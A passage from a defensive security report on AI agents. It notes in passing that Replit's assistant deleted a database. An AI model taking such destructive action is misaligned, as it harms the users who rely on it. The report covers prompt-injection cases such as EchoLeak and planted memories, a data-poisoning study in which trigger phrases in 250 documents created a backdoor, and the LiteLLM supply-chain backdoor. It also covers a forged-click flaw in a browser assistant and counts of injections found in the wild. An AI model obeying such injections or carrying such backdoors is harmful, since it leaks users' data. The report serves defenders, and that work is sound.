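A vendor that accepts a flaw as a vulnerability usually gives it an identifier, a severity rating and a deadline for a fix. Vendors have not treated injections consistently. EchoLeak, the attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE number, but OpenAI closed Rehberger's report of planted memories as a model safety issue.

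The argument against counting prompt injections as security bugs is that everyone already knows models can be tricked, and another wording that works gives the vendor nothing specific to patch. The Linux kernel's developers similarly don't count it as a security bug when users do something they already have the privilege to do. But in an injection, a stranger chooses the action rather than the user, and the harm to the user is the same whether or not the injection counts as a bug.

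Judging the whole product is more useful than judging the model. If a product is supposed to keep strangers from obtaining Dana's files and a prompt injection obtains them, the product has a vulnerability that the vendor can fix by closing the path. If an injection only makes a summary rude, the output is bad but no security boundary has failed. This test depends on the vendor stating which boundaries the product is meant to enforce, so a company should get that statement in writing before it buys.

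The dispute also affects counts of security advisories. Help Net Security lists the agent projects with the most published advisories, led by n8n with 57 and Claude Code with 22. A high count may result as much from closer scrutiny or a greater willingness to publish as from weaker software.

### Logs and incident response

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input and output and every tool call. Failed calls deserve particular attention because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an injection. SC Media also recommends logging changes to the assistant's memory, since a poisoned entry loads again in every later session.

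For each tool call, the log should identify the model version, the messages and documents in the context window, and the rule that allowed or blocked the call. It also has to include the model's output, because a second run may not reproduce it. The log will contain private mail, so the company should limit who can read it. It will also contain the attacker's text, which could hijack any model that the company uses to search the log.

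Suppose Dana discovers that the assistant has sent out the price list. The company first withdraws the assistant's permission to send mail, which takes effect at once and needs no change to the model. It then uses the log to find the message that caused the leak. Everything in the context window up to the last outgoing call may have leaked, so the company has to replace any passwords that were in it.

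Deleting one email may not end the attack, because copies may remain in other inboxes, a search index or a saved memory, and any of them could restart it. After removing the copies, the company adds the attack to its regression suite and restores the permission with a tighter limit.

Some companies also face short reporting deadlines. According to Help Net Security, financial firms have four hours to report a major incident under DORA, the EU's rules for their sector, and companies covered by NIS2, the EU's wider cybersecurity law, have 24 hours to give an early warning. A company that starts collecting evidence only after discovering an incident will struggle to describe it in four hours.

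### Weights, training data and 250 documents

A reviewer can read source code and compare a new version with the last one. Help Net Security describes `postmark-mcp`, a malicious connector for agents that had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a single line that sent data out. Anyone who compared that version with the previous one could have seen the line. But comparing two versions of a model shows billions of slightly different numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them what the model will now do.

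In data poisoning, an attacker adds malicious material to the data that a model learns from. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study of how much material an attacker needs. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with the trigger. In this study, the backdoor made the model produce gibberish.

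About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size tested, while 100 were not reliably enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so an attack that needed a fixed share of the data would have needed more than 20 times as many documents. The 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

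Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't steal anything. The study doesn't establish whether so few documents could teach a much larger model to leak data or write insecure code, or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that commercial models receive. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a huge training set dilutes a small amount of poison.

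Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a random string of six lower-case letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such strings, so a tester who tried a million would have about a 0.05% chance of finding it. A checksum or digital signature doesn't help either, because it confirms only that the company received the file the developer published. Dana's company can ask where a model came from and how its developer selects training data, but its main protection is to limit what the model can do.

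### The LiteLLM backdoor

Attackers often don't need to influence a model. LiteLLM is a package that many agent frameworks use to communicate with language models. In March 2026, versions containing a backdoor were on PyPI for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, according to Help Net Security. The number of victims may be much smaller, because one company's build system can download a package many times.

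The attacker exploited a compromised set-up for Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security, to steal the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish on PyPI, then uploaded two malicious versions under LiteLLM's own name. Checking that the package existed or came from the usual account would not have caught them.

Help Net Security attributes all this to hackerbot-claw, a bot that needed no human direction once launched. That attribution deserves caution because it comes from a news summary of OWASP's report, but the defences are the same whoever was responsible. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM and reviewed updates before installing them would not have received the backdoor during those three hours. Short-lived publishing tokens would have given the attacker less time to use a stolen one.

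Frequent releases make such reviews difficult. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked, seven released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. A company can wait a few days before installing routine updates and make exceptions for urgent security fixes. Waiting would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor, but it doesn't protect against malicious code that stays undetected longer than that.

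### How often attackers inject prompts

Researchers have looked for injections on public web pages, where they are easiest to count. In April 2026, Google reported searching Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for typical injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the matches, and had people review the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude experiments.

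The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's report gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive also leaves out most social media.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Site operators had written 80.6% of the injections, often to disrupt or identify AI crawlers. Only 1.8% came from users' comments.

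When material from two other search services was included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common was an instruction to return random numbers. The researchers tested real injections on 13 models that had to summarise web pages. Models complied in at most 8% of trials when they received plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was preserved.

Both studies can find only phrases that someone thought to search for. The EchoLeak email never mentioned AI, so their searches would probably have missed it. Neither covers private email, so they can't be used to estimate how often someone sends Dana an injection.

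Published incidents are another source of evidence. According to Help Net Security, OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, released in June 2026, links nearly every threat category to vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports, whereas the previous edition mostly described plausible threats. This is stronger evidence that products are vulnerable than that attacks are common, because researchers find many flaws before any attacker uses them.

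OWASP's August list of LLM risks used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes counted for three quarters of the ranking and incidents for one quarter. Prompt injection came first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones become public.

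That may be true, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, or if vendors didn't record injections as vulnerabilities. The data can't distinguish these explanations. Misinformation, by contrast, ranks low in the vote and high in the incident record, which suggests that practitioners underestimate failures that need no attacker.

The SC Media article calls the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. Its author works for a company that sells security products, and so has little reason to play the threat down. While attacks are rare, a company can reasonably fix known software flaws first. But their rarity does little to justify giving an assistant broad permissions, because attackers could adopt published techniques much faster than the company could redesign its system.

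### Ordinary application security or a new discipline

Many failures of AI products are ordinary security bugs. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports Manifold Security's finding that the software never checked whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail. A standard STRIDE analysis could have found this flaw under spoofing. The sandbox flaw in Codex and the stolen LiteLLM token also have conventional remedies.

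Even the advice for prompt injection is partly familiar, since least privilege, isolation and logging are much older than language models. The SC Media article compares the advice to how companies dealt with malware about a decade ago, when they stopped expecting to block every infection and began to limit what an infected computer could reach.

Someone who relies only on experience with conventional software can make serious mistakes. David C has seen many web security specialists treat prompt injection like SQL injection, and people who do this may block known phrases and consider the problem solved. Conventional review, testing and patching also depend on assumptions that don't hold for a model.

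A good security team therefore already knows how to build most of the controls for Dana's assistant, but it needs new methods to measure the model's behaviour, compare versions and decide how much risk to accept from a component it can't inspect. According to Help Net Security, OWASP also argues that companies should stop separating AI safety from AI security for systems that act on live data. An attacker could have used an injection to exploit the same permissions that let Replit's assistant delete a database. Narrower permissions would have prevented both the deletion and such an attack.
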